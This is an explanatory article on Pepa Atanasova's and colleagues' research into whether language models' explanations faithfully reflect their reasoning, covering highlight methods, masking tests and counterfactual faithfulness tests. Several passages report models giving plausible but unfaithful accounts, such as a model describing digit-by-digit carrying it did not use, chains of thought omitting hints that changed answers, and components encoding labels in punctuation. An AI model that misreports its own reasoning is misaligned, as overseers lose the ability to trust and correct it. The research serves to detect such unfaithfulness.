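# Pepa Atanasova on when a model's explanations can be trusted

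## The difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one

Pepa Atanasova, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, argues that an explanation of a language model's answer can convince readers and still be false about the model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce answers through billions of numerical operations that nobody can interpret directly. Researchers have built many methods for explaining these answers, and the models themselves now give fluent reasons on request. In *When Explanations Lie*, a talk she gave in December 2025 and March 2026, Atanasova calls such models "articulate black boxes". She advises testing explanations before relying on them.

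Atanasova came to the subject from automated fact-checking. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2017 paper on finding the claims in political debates that most deserve checking, a doctorate in Copenhagen (2019 to 2022) and a tenure-track post there from 2024. During the doctorate, she and her colleagues built systems that explained verdicts on political claims, then turned to checking explanation methods. Her thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022), covers both.

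### Faithful and plausible

Atanasova calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model made its decision. A plausible explanation sounds convincing to people but may have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) had already urged language technology researchers to stop conflating the two.

Her usual example comes from e-SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In her example, the premise describes a man in glasses and a ragged costume playing a Jaguar electric guitar, and the hypothesis describes a man with glasses and a disheveled outfit playing a guitar. The model answers "entailment" and gives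 the explanation "A ragged costume is a disheveled outfit."

That added sentence is a free-text explanation, an account in ordinary words of why the model gave its answer. A highlight explanation, also called a saliency map or feature attribution, would instead score every word in the two sentences by how much it mattered to the answer, with "ragged" and "disheveled" perhaps near the top. Free text is more expressive because it can include facts and words that don't appear in the input. In a chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning first, comparing the costume with the outfit and one guitar with the other, and then answers. Atanasova treats chain of thought as a second kind of free text, "explain-then-predict" rather than "predict-then-explain". The order matters because an explanation can influence the answer only if it is written first.

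Nobody can tell whether the sentence about the ragged costume is faithful just by reading it. It is the reason a careful person would give, but the model might have answered "entailment" only because "glasses" and "guitar" occur in both sentences. Atanasova's thesis cites evidence that models can do well on this task when given only one of the two sentences, and a model that worked that way would not have compared the clothes in them.

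An invented loan example in her talk shows what an unfaithful explanation can hide. A model rates a loan application as high risk, and the explanation cites a low credit score and a high debt ratio, but the applicant's postcode drove the rating. If the applicant does have a low score and heavy debts, a loan officer who checks the file will confirm both facts and may not notice that neither caused the rating. Paying off the debts and reapplying from the same address would leave the rating unchanged, while moving house and changing nothing else would lower it. The explanation would also mislead an auditor looking for discrimination, because lenders have good reason to weigh debt, while a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Jacovi and Goldberg have a similar worry about a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation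 may be the worst case there, since the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning.

An explanation can also be faithful and look absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), discuss models in which a selector picks some words out of a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation, because the predictor provably saw nothing else. But the usual training doesn't prevent the two components from using the selection as a code, in which the selector picks commas for one class and full stops for another. A user would see a film review with its commas highlighted and the verdict "negative". The highlighting would accurately show what the predictor used, but nobody would find it convincing.

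Jacovi and Goldberg looked for traces of such codes. They gave a separate classifier only the pattern of selected positions, without the words, and used it to predict the original model's decision. On IMDB film reviews, it scored 69% for one model, where random guessing gives 50%. They add that this does not prove the predictor used the code, but it does mean that the accepted definition of a faithful highlight allows such a code.

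### Why approval is not enough

Atanasova's case against relying on convincing explanations comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation helps someone judge a model only if it reports what moved the model.
2. When people approve of an explanation, their approval measures its plausibility.
3. Plausibility and faithfulness can come apart.
4. So people's approval of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

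Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, derive the first premise from the purpose of explanations, which is to provide evidence on whether a model is trustworthy. The premise applies to judging models, not single answers. Someone who reads the explanation that a ragged costume is a disheveled outfit can see that "entailment" is correct, however the model got there, but cannot predict how the model will handle the next pair of sentences.

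Jacovi and Goldberg support the second premise by arguing that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They extend the point to studies that measure whether explanations help users make better decisions. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reflect nothing of how the model works. Atanasova adds in her thesis that human judges of explanations often disagree with one another and may be recording how appealing an explanation is.

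The conclusion does not fully follow. Approval and faithfulness could usually go together even if they sometimes do not, and approval would then be some evidence of faithfulness. But finding out how often they go together requires measuring faithfulness without relying on approval. Atanasova and her colleagues did this for highlights in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), where they measured faithfulness and agreement with human annotators separately. A safer conclusion is that approval cannot be treated as evidence of faithfulness until a separate test has shown that the two go together for that kind of model and explanation.

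### Why free text is especially suspect

Atanasova gives several reasons why a model's explanations in ordinary sentences may be unfaithful. One is that the model can write them after it has already answered. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) describe a procedure in which a model *M* first takes an input *x* and returns an answer, *y* = *M*(*x*), then takes both the input and the answer and returns an explanation, *e* = *M*(*x*, *y*) (the notation here omits the prompts). The second computation doesn't have to repeat the first. The model only has to find a reason that fits *y*, and it could do that just as well for an answer that someone else had supplied.

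Atanasova and colleagues compared explanations that models wrote after being given a label with explanations they wrote without one. Neither kind was consistently more faithful.

Training can also make explanations convincing without making them faithful. In datasets like e-SNLI, people wrote an explanation for each correct label, and developers train models to reproduce those explanations. The writers were explaining the label and knew nothing about the models that would later learn from their work. This training therefore rewards a model for giving the explanation a person would have given, and never checks it against the model's own computation. Current chatbots can explain an answer without a special dataset, but Atanasova makes the same complaint about them, that developers optimise for the quality of the explanation and not for its faithfulness. The better that optimisation works, the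 harder it is for a reader to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warn that convincing but wrong explanations can lead to unsupported confidence in the model.

Her last reason is that a model computes in parallel over a very large number of continuous values, while an explanation is a sequence of words from a finite vocabulary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a small example of this mismatch, which other researchers found by tracing the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined features for calculating a sum with something like a lookup table, which covered cases such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught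 in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying.

### Ruled out, or a matter of degree?

If a faithful explanation had to report every operation in the model, the mismatch would rule faithfulness out. Jacovi and Goldberg accept something close to this, since an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information and will depart from that reasoning on some inputs. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded notion that would let researchers say how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. In her thesis, Atanasova follows them in preferring to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than judge a method by a few counter-examples. Even Barez and colleagues do not require a chain of thought to put every computation into words, despite what their paper's title suggests. They ask that it identify the causally important factors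 and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that critics often mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. To tell the two apart, they added a hint to multiple-choice questions, pointing to an option the model had not chosen, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that option. They then sampled many chains of thought for each question. If the model had left the hint out for brevity, some of the samples should mention it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in the question's metadata, sampling more chains of thought made hardly any difference.

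So abbreviation explains some of the omissions, but a good deal remains unexplained. It also does little to help a user, who normally reads one explanation, not sixteen.

Abbreviation can excuse an explanation for leaving out causes, but it cannot excuse the loan explanation for naming two factors that did not influence the model. The model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is harder to classify. Barez and colleagues call it incomplete rather than false, which seems generous, since the model also described a carrying procedure that does not appear among the features they report. On balance, the mismatch between computation and language makes faithfulness a matter of degree, but an explanation that substitutes one cause for another is still unfaithful.

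### Is "faithful" clear enough?

In their 2021 paper, Jacovi and Goldberg object to the definition itself, concluding that the demand for faithfulness is "vague and incomplete". They think it is incomplete because the explanation that highlights commas satisfies the accepted definition but is useless. They illustrate the vagueness with another invented case. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "disappointed" only that it is so short. A model with a selector and a predictor wrongly classifies the review as negative. The word "Iran", which in this example is associated with negative reviews, swayed the selector. But its developers trained it to imitate the highlights that people choose, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it passes only "disappointed" to the predictor.

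"Disappointed" is a faithful explanation by the accepted definition, because the predictor received no other input. But it hides the real cause by any ordinary standard, much as the credit score hid the postcode. Whether it counts as faithful depends on whether "the model" means the predictor or the whole system, and on what a reader takes a highlighted word to mean.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a stricter standard, "aligned faithfulness". The explanation must describe the causes of the decision accurately, and the model must behave as people will assume from an explanation of that form. They refuse to fix the definition by adding plausibility, because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision. A system built to persuade serves a different purpose, and it is most dangerous when its answer is wrong.

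Atanasova's conclusion still holds, since Jacovi and Goldberg trust human approval no more than she does. But her first premise is incomplete, because a report of what influenced the model helps people judge the model only if they read the report correctly. Her definition also needs more detail before anyone can test against it, because "how the model actually made its decision" does not specify which causes count or how many an explanation must name. Different tests settle these questions differently. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with six measures of faithfulness on three models. Optimising a model for one measure of how its written reasoning relates to its answer did not always improve its results on the others, so a faithfulness score means little unless readers know which test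 produced it.

Atanasova and colleagues explicitly count a word as a reason for the model's answer if inserting it into the input changes that answer, and they expect the new explanation to mention the word. They concede that an explanation that omits it may still be faithful to other factors that contributed to the answer.

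## Why highlighting methods must be checked before use

Different highlighting methods can give the same word very different scores. Atanasova argues in her thesis that methods for explaining models must themselves meet standards such as robustness and faithfulness. For highlights, the usual check is to remove the top-scoring words and see whether the model's answer changes.

### How the methods score words

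A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the basic version of BERT, a widely used model from 2018. Gradient methods calculate how much an answer's score would change if each number changed slightly. The simplest, called Saliency, uses these rates of change directly. Input-times-gradient multiplies each rate by the number itself, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. For basic BERT, all three methods produce 768 values per word, and the user must choose how to combine them into one score.

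Perturbation methods change the input and run the model again. Occlusion, also known as feature ablation or leave-one-out, blanks out one word at a time and records the change in the output. Shapley value sampling, which comes from game theory, adds a word to many selections of the other words and averages the change in the output.

Simplification methods replace the model with something easier to read. The best known, LIME, fits a linear model that approximates the original on inputs close to the one being explained, then uses the linear model's weights as the word scores.

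These methods can disagree even when each is calculated correctly. For example, a classifier might call a film review negative if it contains "dull" or "boring". If a review contains both, blanking out either word leaves the verdict unchanged, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, and a reader who saw only those scores would think that neither word mattered. Shapley sampling also covers versions of the review with neither word. Adding either word to one of those changes the verdict, but then adding the other does not, so each word gets half the credit. A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it may not predict what happens when a word is removed.

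### The 2020 comparison

Atanasova, Jakob Grue Simonsen, Christina Lioma and Isabelle Augenstein compared the three families in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. The study's models are tiny by current standards. One was BERT, which has 110 million parameters and uses the Transformer architecture, as today's chatbots do. The others were a convolutional network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The researchers trained five copies of each on e-SNLI, on film reviews and on tweets labelled by sentiment. In all three datasets, people had marked the words that justified the label.

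They measured five diagnostic properties:

- Agreement with human rationales: how well the highest-scoring words match the ones people marked.
- Confidence indication: how accurately the highlights predict the model's confidence in its answer.
- Faithfulness: how much the model's performance suffers when the highest-scoring words disappear.
- Rationale consistency: whether two copies of a model that process an input similarly, judging by their internal activations, also get similar highlights.
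- Dataset consistency: whether two inputs that one model processes similarly get similar highlights.

The faithfulness measure works as follows:

1. Rank the words of every test input by their scores.
2. Mask the top 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, which gives eleven versions of the test set.
3. Run the model on each version and record the loss of performance, *P*(0) − *P*(*i*), where *P*(*i*) is the performance with *i*% of the words masked.
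4. Plot the loss against the share of words masked and take the area under the curve.

If a ranking is faithful, performance drops sharply early on, so a larger area should be better. In the published results, however, lower scores are better, which would make sense if the area were measured under the curve of remaining performance.

The table shows some of the results for BERT. The mean score combines all five properties on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For the masking score, lower is better.

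| Method | Mean score, e-SNLI | Masking score, e-SNLI | Mean score, film reviews | Masking score, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random highlights | 0.201 | 56.05 | 0.517 | 49.26 |
| Input-times-gradient, L2 norm | 0.796 | 37.05 | 0.676 | 50.22 |
| Input-times-gradient, average | 0.364 | 56.98 | 0.432 | 64.47 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.781 | 38.01 | 0.687 | 49.05 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 55.24 | 0.323 | 69.00 |
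| Shapley value sampling | 0.479 | 56.05 | 0.481 | 65.84 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 48.14 | 0.604 | 59.04 |

On e-SNLI, the mean score of input-times-gradient depends on how the user combines the 768 values for each word. It is 0.796 with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and 0.364 with a plain average. Suppose a word had two values, 3 and −3. Their average is 0, so the word would seem irrelevant, but their L2 norm is about 4.2. The researchers suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. A user who installed input-times-gradient without checking this setting could get one of the best methods in the study or one of the worst.

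On film reviews, random highlights scored higher (0.517) than occlusion (0.323). The reviews average 835 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 27 for e-SNLI. Blanking out one token in 835 probably rarely changes the model's verdict much, so occlusion has little basis for ranking the tokens.

Gradient methods did best overall. At least one of them had the best or second-best mean score for every model and dataset. They also needed little computation. On film reviews with BERT, Shapley sampling took about 4,500 times as many operations as Saliency, a gradient method. The main exception was confidence indication, where Shapley sampling, LIME and occlusion did better, which is expected because they work by measuring changes in the model's confidence.

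But a method can have a high mean score and still fail on the property that matters most. Saliency with the L2 norm had the highest mean score for BERT on film reviews, yet its masking score was 49.05, about the same as the 49.26 for random highlights. By this test, someone who wanted to know why BERT had called a review negative would have learned no more from its highlights than from random words.

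The researchers also report that high faithfulness did not necessarily come with high human agreement, or the reverse. On e-SNLI, input-times-gradient (L2 norm) had a better masking score for the convolutional network than for BERT (31.55 against 37.05, where lower is better), but matched the human marks less well (0.580 against 0.624). This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the convolutional network was less accurate to begin with, which probably lowers its masking score. For BERT alone, the same method ranked first on both measures. So faithfulness and human agreement are distinct, but these results don't show that improving one worsens the other.

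Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, found a clearer conflict when they compared highlights of single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, such as a phrase in the premise and its counterpart in the hypothesis. Phrases contain more words, so each test removed the same number of words for every type. Phrase pairs agreed with human annotators better than single words did, and in 9 of 12 comparisons they were the most helpful to a second model that had to predict the first model's answers. But when the highlighted text was removed, the answer changed most often for single words in 7 comparisons and for word pairs in 5. Phrase pairs never ranked first on this test. No type was best on every property, and a developer who chose by human agreement would have missed more of the words that the answer depended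 on.

### Is masking a fair test?

Both studies measure faithfulness by removing words. A well-known objection is that a model trained on complete sentences may perform badly on a film review with half its words blanked out because the input is unnatural, not because it has lost words it relied on. Comparing the result with random masking only partly solves this, because some patterns of gaps may differ more from the training text than others.

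One early remedy was to retrain the model on the masked texts. Madsen, in *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?*, points out that this takes ten rounds of retraining for each dataset and explanation method. It also measures a different model from the one in use, which can create false confidence in an explanation.

A better remedy is to train a model to handle missing words from the start. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, left half of each training batch intact and masked the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. They tried this on 16 datasets with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. With every word masked, the models did as well as always guessing the most common class, which is about the best one can expect, while normally trained models did worse. In a statistical test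 on the models' internal activations, masked inputs consistently passed as normal only after the special training.

They could then measure faithfulness on the model itself. They masked the most important words, recalculated the scores, masked the next most important words, and so on. Recalculating accounts for cases like "dull" and "boring", where one word becomes important only once the other is masked.

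This time occlusion did better than the gradient methods, reversing the 2020 ranking. On SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, it scored 51.6 on a scale where random highlights score 0. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 31.8. Much of this lead came from separating words that support the answer from words that oppose it. When the researchers ignored that distinction, occlusion scored 16.6 and integrated gradients 13.7, and on a synthetic question-answering dataset the two were about level. Occlusion also has an advantage in this test because it ranks words by masking them, and the test masks them too. These results show that the 2020 ranking does not always hold for the two families of methods, but they don't prove that occlusion is better in general.

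The remedy requires special training, so it cannot be used to check the highlights of a model that a company has already deployed. Madsen and colleagues developed it for models that fill in gaps in a text, and they expect it to be harder to apply to models that predict the next word, as chatbots do.

### Cases where the source is known

Researchers can also answer the objection by testing highlights on cases where they already know what the highlights should show. Some earlier studies planted misleading cues in real datasets and checked whether highlights marked them, but the results applied only to models trained on the altered data. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) found a way to run this kind of test on existing models in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026.

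They ask whether highlights reveal if a model took its answer from a text it was given or from memory. First they put a question to the model without any text, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. If the model answers "Newport", they add a passage that gives a different answer. A model that now says "Ankara" must have got it from the passage. There are four scenarios:

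- Conflicting: one passage contradicts the model's memory, for instance by placing the club in Ankara.
- Irrelevant: one passage is about something else but contains a tempting wrong answer, such as a wrestling company with headquarters in Santiago.
- Double-conflicting: two passages contradict the model's memory and each other, one naming Ankara and the other Calgary.
- Mixed: one passage is irrelevant and the other conflicting.

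The researchers also swapped the order of the two passages. Passages averaged about 40 tokens in two of the four datasets and several hundred in the other two. The five models ranged from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

They used three measures. The first, rank margin, is how much higher the passage's words rank on average among the top five highlights when the model used the passage than when it answered from memory. If their average position is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second, the margin is +1. With two passages, they also compared the used passage with the unused one within the same input. The second, simulatability, is the share of uncertainty about the model's source that the top five scores remove, or (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)) / *H*(*Y*), where *Y* is the source, *X* the scores and *H* the uncertainty. The third is 1 divided by the rank of the answer word in the passage, averaged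 over all cases. If "Ankara" ranked first in one case and tenth in another, it would be 0.55.

The methods were occlusion, integrated gradients, attention and MechLight, which the team adapted from research on models' internal mechanisms. Attention and MechLight both use attention heads, components that give each earlier word a weight and pass on information from the words with high weights. The attention method uses the most influential head in the model's last layer. MechLight searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over its rival, and uses that head's weights as the highlights. For example, a head that adds 2 to the score of the answer "Ankara" and 0.5 to the score of its rival "Newport" gets the difference, 1.5.

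MechLight did best overall, though not on every measure. In the conflicting scenario, occlusion removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty about the source and MechLight about 16.5%, but occlusion's results varied much more between models and datasets. Integrated gradients and attention removed about 9%. With two passages, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used and occlusion removed 17.9%, so even the best method left about three quarters of it.

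Integrated gradients did much better at finding the answer word. In the conflicting scenario, its median score was 0.310, close to MechLight's 0.345 and well above occlusion's 0.175. With two passages, it averaged 0.436, compared with MechLight's 0.526. The paper's conclusion that gradient methods are of little value is therefore too broad. These methods gave little indication of whether the model had relied on the passage, but when it had, they were fairly good at locating the answer.

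Every method got worse with longer text. In ConflictQA, one of the two datasets with long passages, all of them did poorly at ranking the answer word among the top ten. The researchers looked at 50 failures from each dataset. In each failure, the model had copied the answer from the passage, but none of the top five highlights included it. Some highlights fell on punctuation or words like "The", and others on names close to the answer or on the question.

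Each method also had a position bias when the passages were long. Occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The bias persisted when the researchers swapped the passages, and they could not tell how much of it came from the models and how much from the methods.

These known answers also have limits. A model that is given the passage about Ankara and still answers "Newport" may have used the passage in rejecting it, so low scores for the passage's words are not obviously correct. The test also leaves out passages that agree with the model's memory, because the answer then doesn't show whether it came from the passage or from memory. And MechLight needs the rival answer in advance, which users rarely have.

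### Choosing a method

Gradient methods did best in 2020 but mostly failed in the later study because the task, the models and the scoring had all changed. In 2020, models sorted texts into a few classes, and the input text was the only thing to explain. In the later study, an answer could also come from the model's memory, which no method can highlight because it isn't in the input. The later models were also larger and produced text word by word. The 2020 study scored methods by their mean across five properties, while the later study checked them against a known source.

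Sun and colleagues also used a slightly different method, adding up the positive and negative values for each word. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as the averaging that did so badly in *A Diagnostic Study*. Their results therefore don't rule out that a gradient method with the L2 norm would have done better.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that highlights can score high on faithfulness without being good indicators of what a model used. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the larger models, masking the words that attention highlighted in long conflicting passages hurt the answer more than masking the words highlighted by any other method. By that test, attention was the most faithful method and MechLight the least. Yet attention was nearly useless for telling whether the model had used the passage, and a masking test alone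 would not have revealed this. Both results can hold because words can matter to an answer and still rank much the same whichever source the model relies on.

Users should choose a highlighting method by how well it does their task on their own model, with texts of the length they plan to use, rather than by its reputation or its average score on someone else's task. For example, a newsroom that wants to know which of two documents its fact-checking model relied on could give the model pairs of documents with contradictory invented facts, in both orders, and count how often the highlights point to the document that supplied the answer. If they mostly point to whichever document comes last, the newsroom should not use them for that purpose.

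## Testing whether a model's written explanations are faithful

Masking tests work only for highlights, because a written explanation such as "Not all men are tall" doesn't score the words of the input, so researchers can't tell which ones to blank out. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues therefore designed two other tests that change the input and check the model's explanations against its answers.

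### The counterfactual test

This test introduces a cause deliberately, then checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Record the model's answer to an input.
2. Insert a word or short phrase into the input and run the model again.
3. If the answer stays the same, try another insertion. As Sun notes, an unchanged answer gives no information about faithfulness.
4. If the answer changes, look for the inserted words in the new explanation. If none of them appears, count the explanation as unfaithful.

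In one case, the premise described a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." The researchers then changed "a suit" to "a blue suit". The model switched to "contradiction", which is sensible because the suit in the premise is black. But its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which leaves out the colour and is untrue.

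A separate model, the editor, proposed the insertions. The researchers trained it to fill gaps in a text so that the text fitted a given answer, then used it to generate words that would make the text fit a different answer. It proposed four candidates at each of four random positions. For comparison, the researchers also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs.

Atanasova's example of the ragged costume comes from the random insertions. The full hypothesis also mentions a drummer. When the word "semi-formal" was inserted to describe the drummer, the model changed its answer from "entailment" to "neutral" and now explained that not all ragged costumes are disheveled.

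### The input reconstruction test

If an explanation gives the model's real reasons, those reasons should be enough to produce the same answer. The researchers took the reasons from an explanation, built a new input from them alone and ran the model on it. If the answer changed, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

For example, a premise described many people talking to each other outside a building, and the hypothesis was that they were having a chat before going in to work. The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the premise was changed to "People are talking" and the hypothesis to "They are having a chat", the model answered "entailment" and called one sentence a rephrasing of the other. A likelier reason for the original answer is that the premise doesn't mention work, but the explanation left that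 out.

Extracting reasons automatically is difficult. On e-SNLI, most explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so X and Y can serve as the new premise and hypothesis if both are full sentences. In ComVE, the model must pick which of two sentences violates common sense, and the researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. One model correctly picked "Monkeys have long necks" and gave the explanation "Monkeys have short necks." Given those two sentences, it picked its own explanation as the violation. The researchers found no workable rule for CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with three possible answers.

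### What the tests caught

The study used T5-base, a small model from 2020, in four set-ups. Either one model produced both the answers and the explanations, or a separate model produced each, and the explanations were written with or without a given label. The table shows the highest rates in any set-up, with the editor's insertions and the random ones combined. The two counterfactual rates in each row come from the same set-up.

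| Dataset | Counterfactual test, share of all cases | Counterfactual test, share of cases where the answer changed | Input reconstruction, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 37.04% | 55.03% | 9.7% |
| CoS-E | 59.04% | 87.54% | not possible |
| ComVE | 51.90% | 83.98% | 40.3% |

Among cases where the answer changed, rates ranged from about 41% to 88% across all set-ups and kinds of insertion. Using one model or two made no consistent difference. In her talk, Atanasova gives "up to 55%" for the counterfactual test, below the paper's maximum for all cases. The paper's text gives up to 14% for reconstruction on e-SNLI, but its table has nothing above 9.7%.

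The reconstruction test flagged far more explanations as unfaithful on ComVE than on e-SNLI. Part of the gap arises because the researchers could rebuild an input for every ComVE case but for only 39% to 45% of e-SNLI cases. Among the cases they could rebuild, the test flagged 17% to 24% on e-SNLI and 23% to 40% on ComVE.

These figures don't estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful overall. One unmentioned insertion is enough to count a case as unfaithful, so the rate depends on how many insertions the researchers try, and they acknowledge that trying more could raise it. Some insertions also produced odd text, such as "Where outside can books be read?" A model that passed both tests perfectly could still give unfaithful explanations, because the tests check for only some kinds of unfaithfulness.

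### What a failed test shows

An explanation that fails the counterfactual test may be incomplete rather than false. The insertion may also have shifted the model's attention to a different part of the input. For example, "semi-formal" may have made the model weigh the clothing differently, so that the costume really was the immediate reason for "neutral". Even then, the explanation would mislead a reader who wanted to know what to change to get the old answer back. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that such shifts are rare but did not test this.

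Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise the more basic objection that both tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with each other without examining its internal workings. A model's answers and explanations could match even if separate internal processes produced them.

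This is a good reason not to trust a passed test. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a failed one, since Parcalabescu and Frank themselves call self-consistency a necessary condition of faithfulness. In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel, Heess and colleagues reply that changing the input is an experiment on the model. If adding "blue" changes the answer, the answer depends on that word in that context, whatever happens inside the model. A failed counterfactual test therefore shows that the explanation left out something that affected the answer.

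A failed reconstruction is harder to interpret because the rebuilt input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, an objection critics also raise against masking. An explanation also normally relies on the rest of the input without restating it. The failure is most serious when the model's output contradicts its own stated reason, as it did in the monkeys example.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran both tests on 11 open models, with 100 examples per task, and reported the share of explanations that passed. On ComVE, the chat version of Llama 2 7B passed the counterfactual test in 86% of cases and the reconstruction test in 19%. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed the counterfactual test in 35% of cases and the reconstruction test in 100%. Parcalabescu and Frank note that GPT-2 often keeps its answer when the input changes, which can make it look consistent. The tests rank these two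 models in opposite orders, so they can't both be good general measures of faithfulness.

### Better scoring and larger models

A model could pass the counterfactual test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues identified this flaw in 2024. They also found that the test only registers a change in the top answer, so a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count, while a shift from 1% to 49% does not.

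Their version measures how much each insertion changes the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance, ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|, where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of each answer *x* before and after. When they changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses", the model's probability that the horses being scrawny contradicted the premise rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, and the distance was 0.70. They then calculated the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A correlation of 0 means mentions carry no information about which words mattered.

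When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, it did best by the original test on ECQA, another set of common-sense questions, where only 24.1% of its explanations failed, compared with 29.3% on e-SNLI. The new score, a correlation, was just 0.083 on ECQA, probably because the explanations repeated so much of the question, but 0.411 on e-SNLI. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions reached only 0.245 and 0.227 on e-SNLI, an early sign that larger models might explain themselves better.

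Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, followed this up with 75 models from 13 families and 20,000 insertions per dataset. They asked models for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and measured how well the explanations' mentions of inserted words distinguished those that had changed the answer from those that had not. Within each family, larger models did better. Parcalabescu and Frank had found no trend with size, but they used far fewer models and examples and the original scoring, so the 2025 result is the stronger evidence for this kind of test.

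Large models still failed some cases. Given a text about an older man sweeping the ground near a building, Qwen2.5-72B answered with near certainty that the text didn't establish whether he was outdoors. When the text described the building as "greyish", the model switched to "entailment" with 93.8% probability. It explained that sweeping the ground implied being outdoors, though it hadn't treated the same clue as sufficient before the change.

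Such cases are becoming harder to find. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed this model's answer, which leaves the test few cases to examine. The researchers also warn that common-sense questions give an accurate model no incentive to misreport how it reached its answer. Good results on them may not carry over to cases where people would disapprove of the real reason.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

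Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from what explanations are for. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. They gave 18 models records from seven datasets, such as a patient's details, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a similar record, which differed in at most two features, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

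(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models at the start of 2026 but have since been overtaken. Scores rose with size among the Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among the Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. Size may matter mostly for weak models.

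This is the best evidence so far that current models' explanations contain real information about their behaviour, but most of that information may not come from self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. An outside model without access to how the answer was produced could thus provide about nine tenths of the benefit. Only the remaining tenth, which appeared in every family, supports the claim that models have some special access to their own reasons.

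Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, scoring 6.0% on average, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. An average gain therefore gives little assurance to someone who has to rely on a particular explanation of a contested decision.

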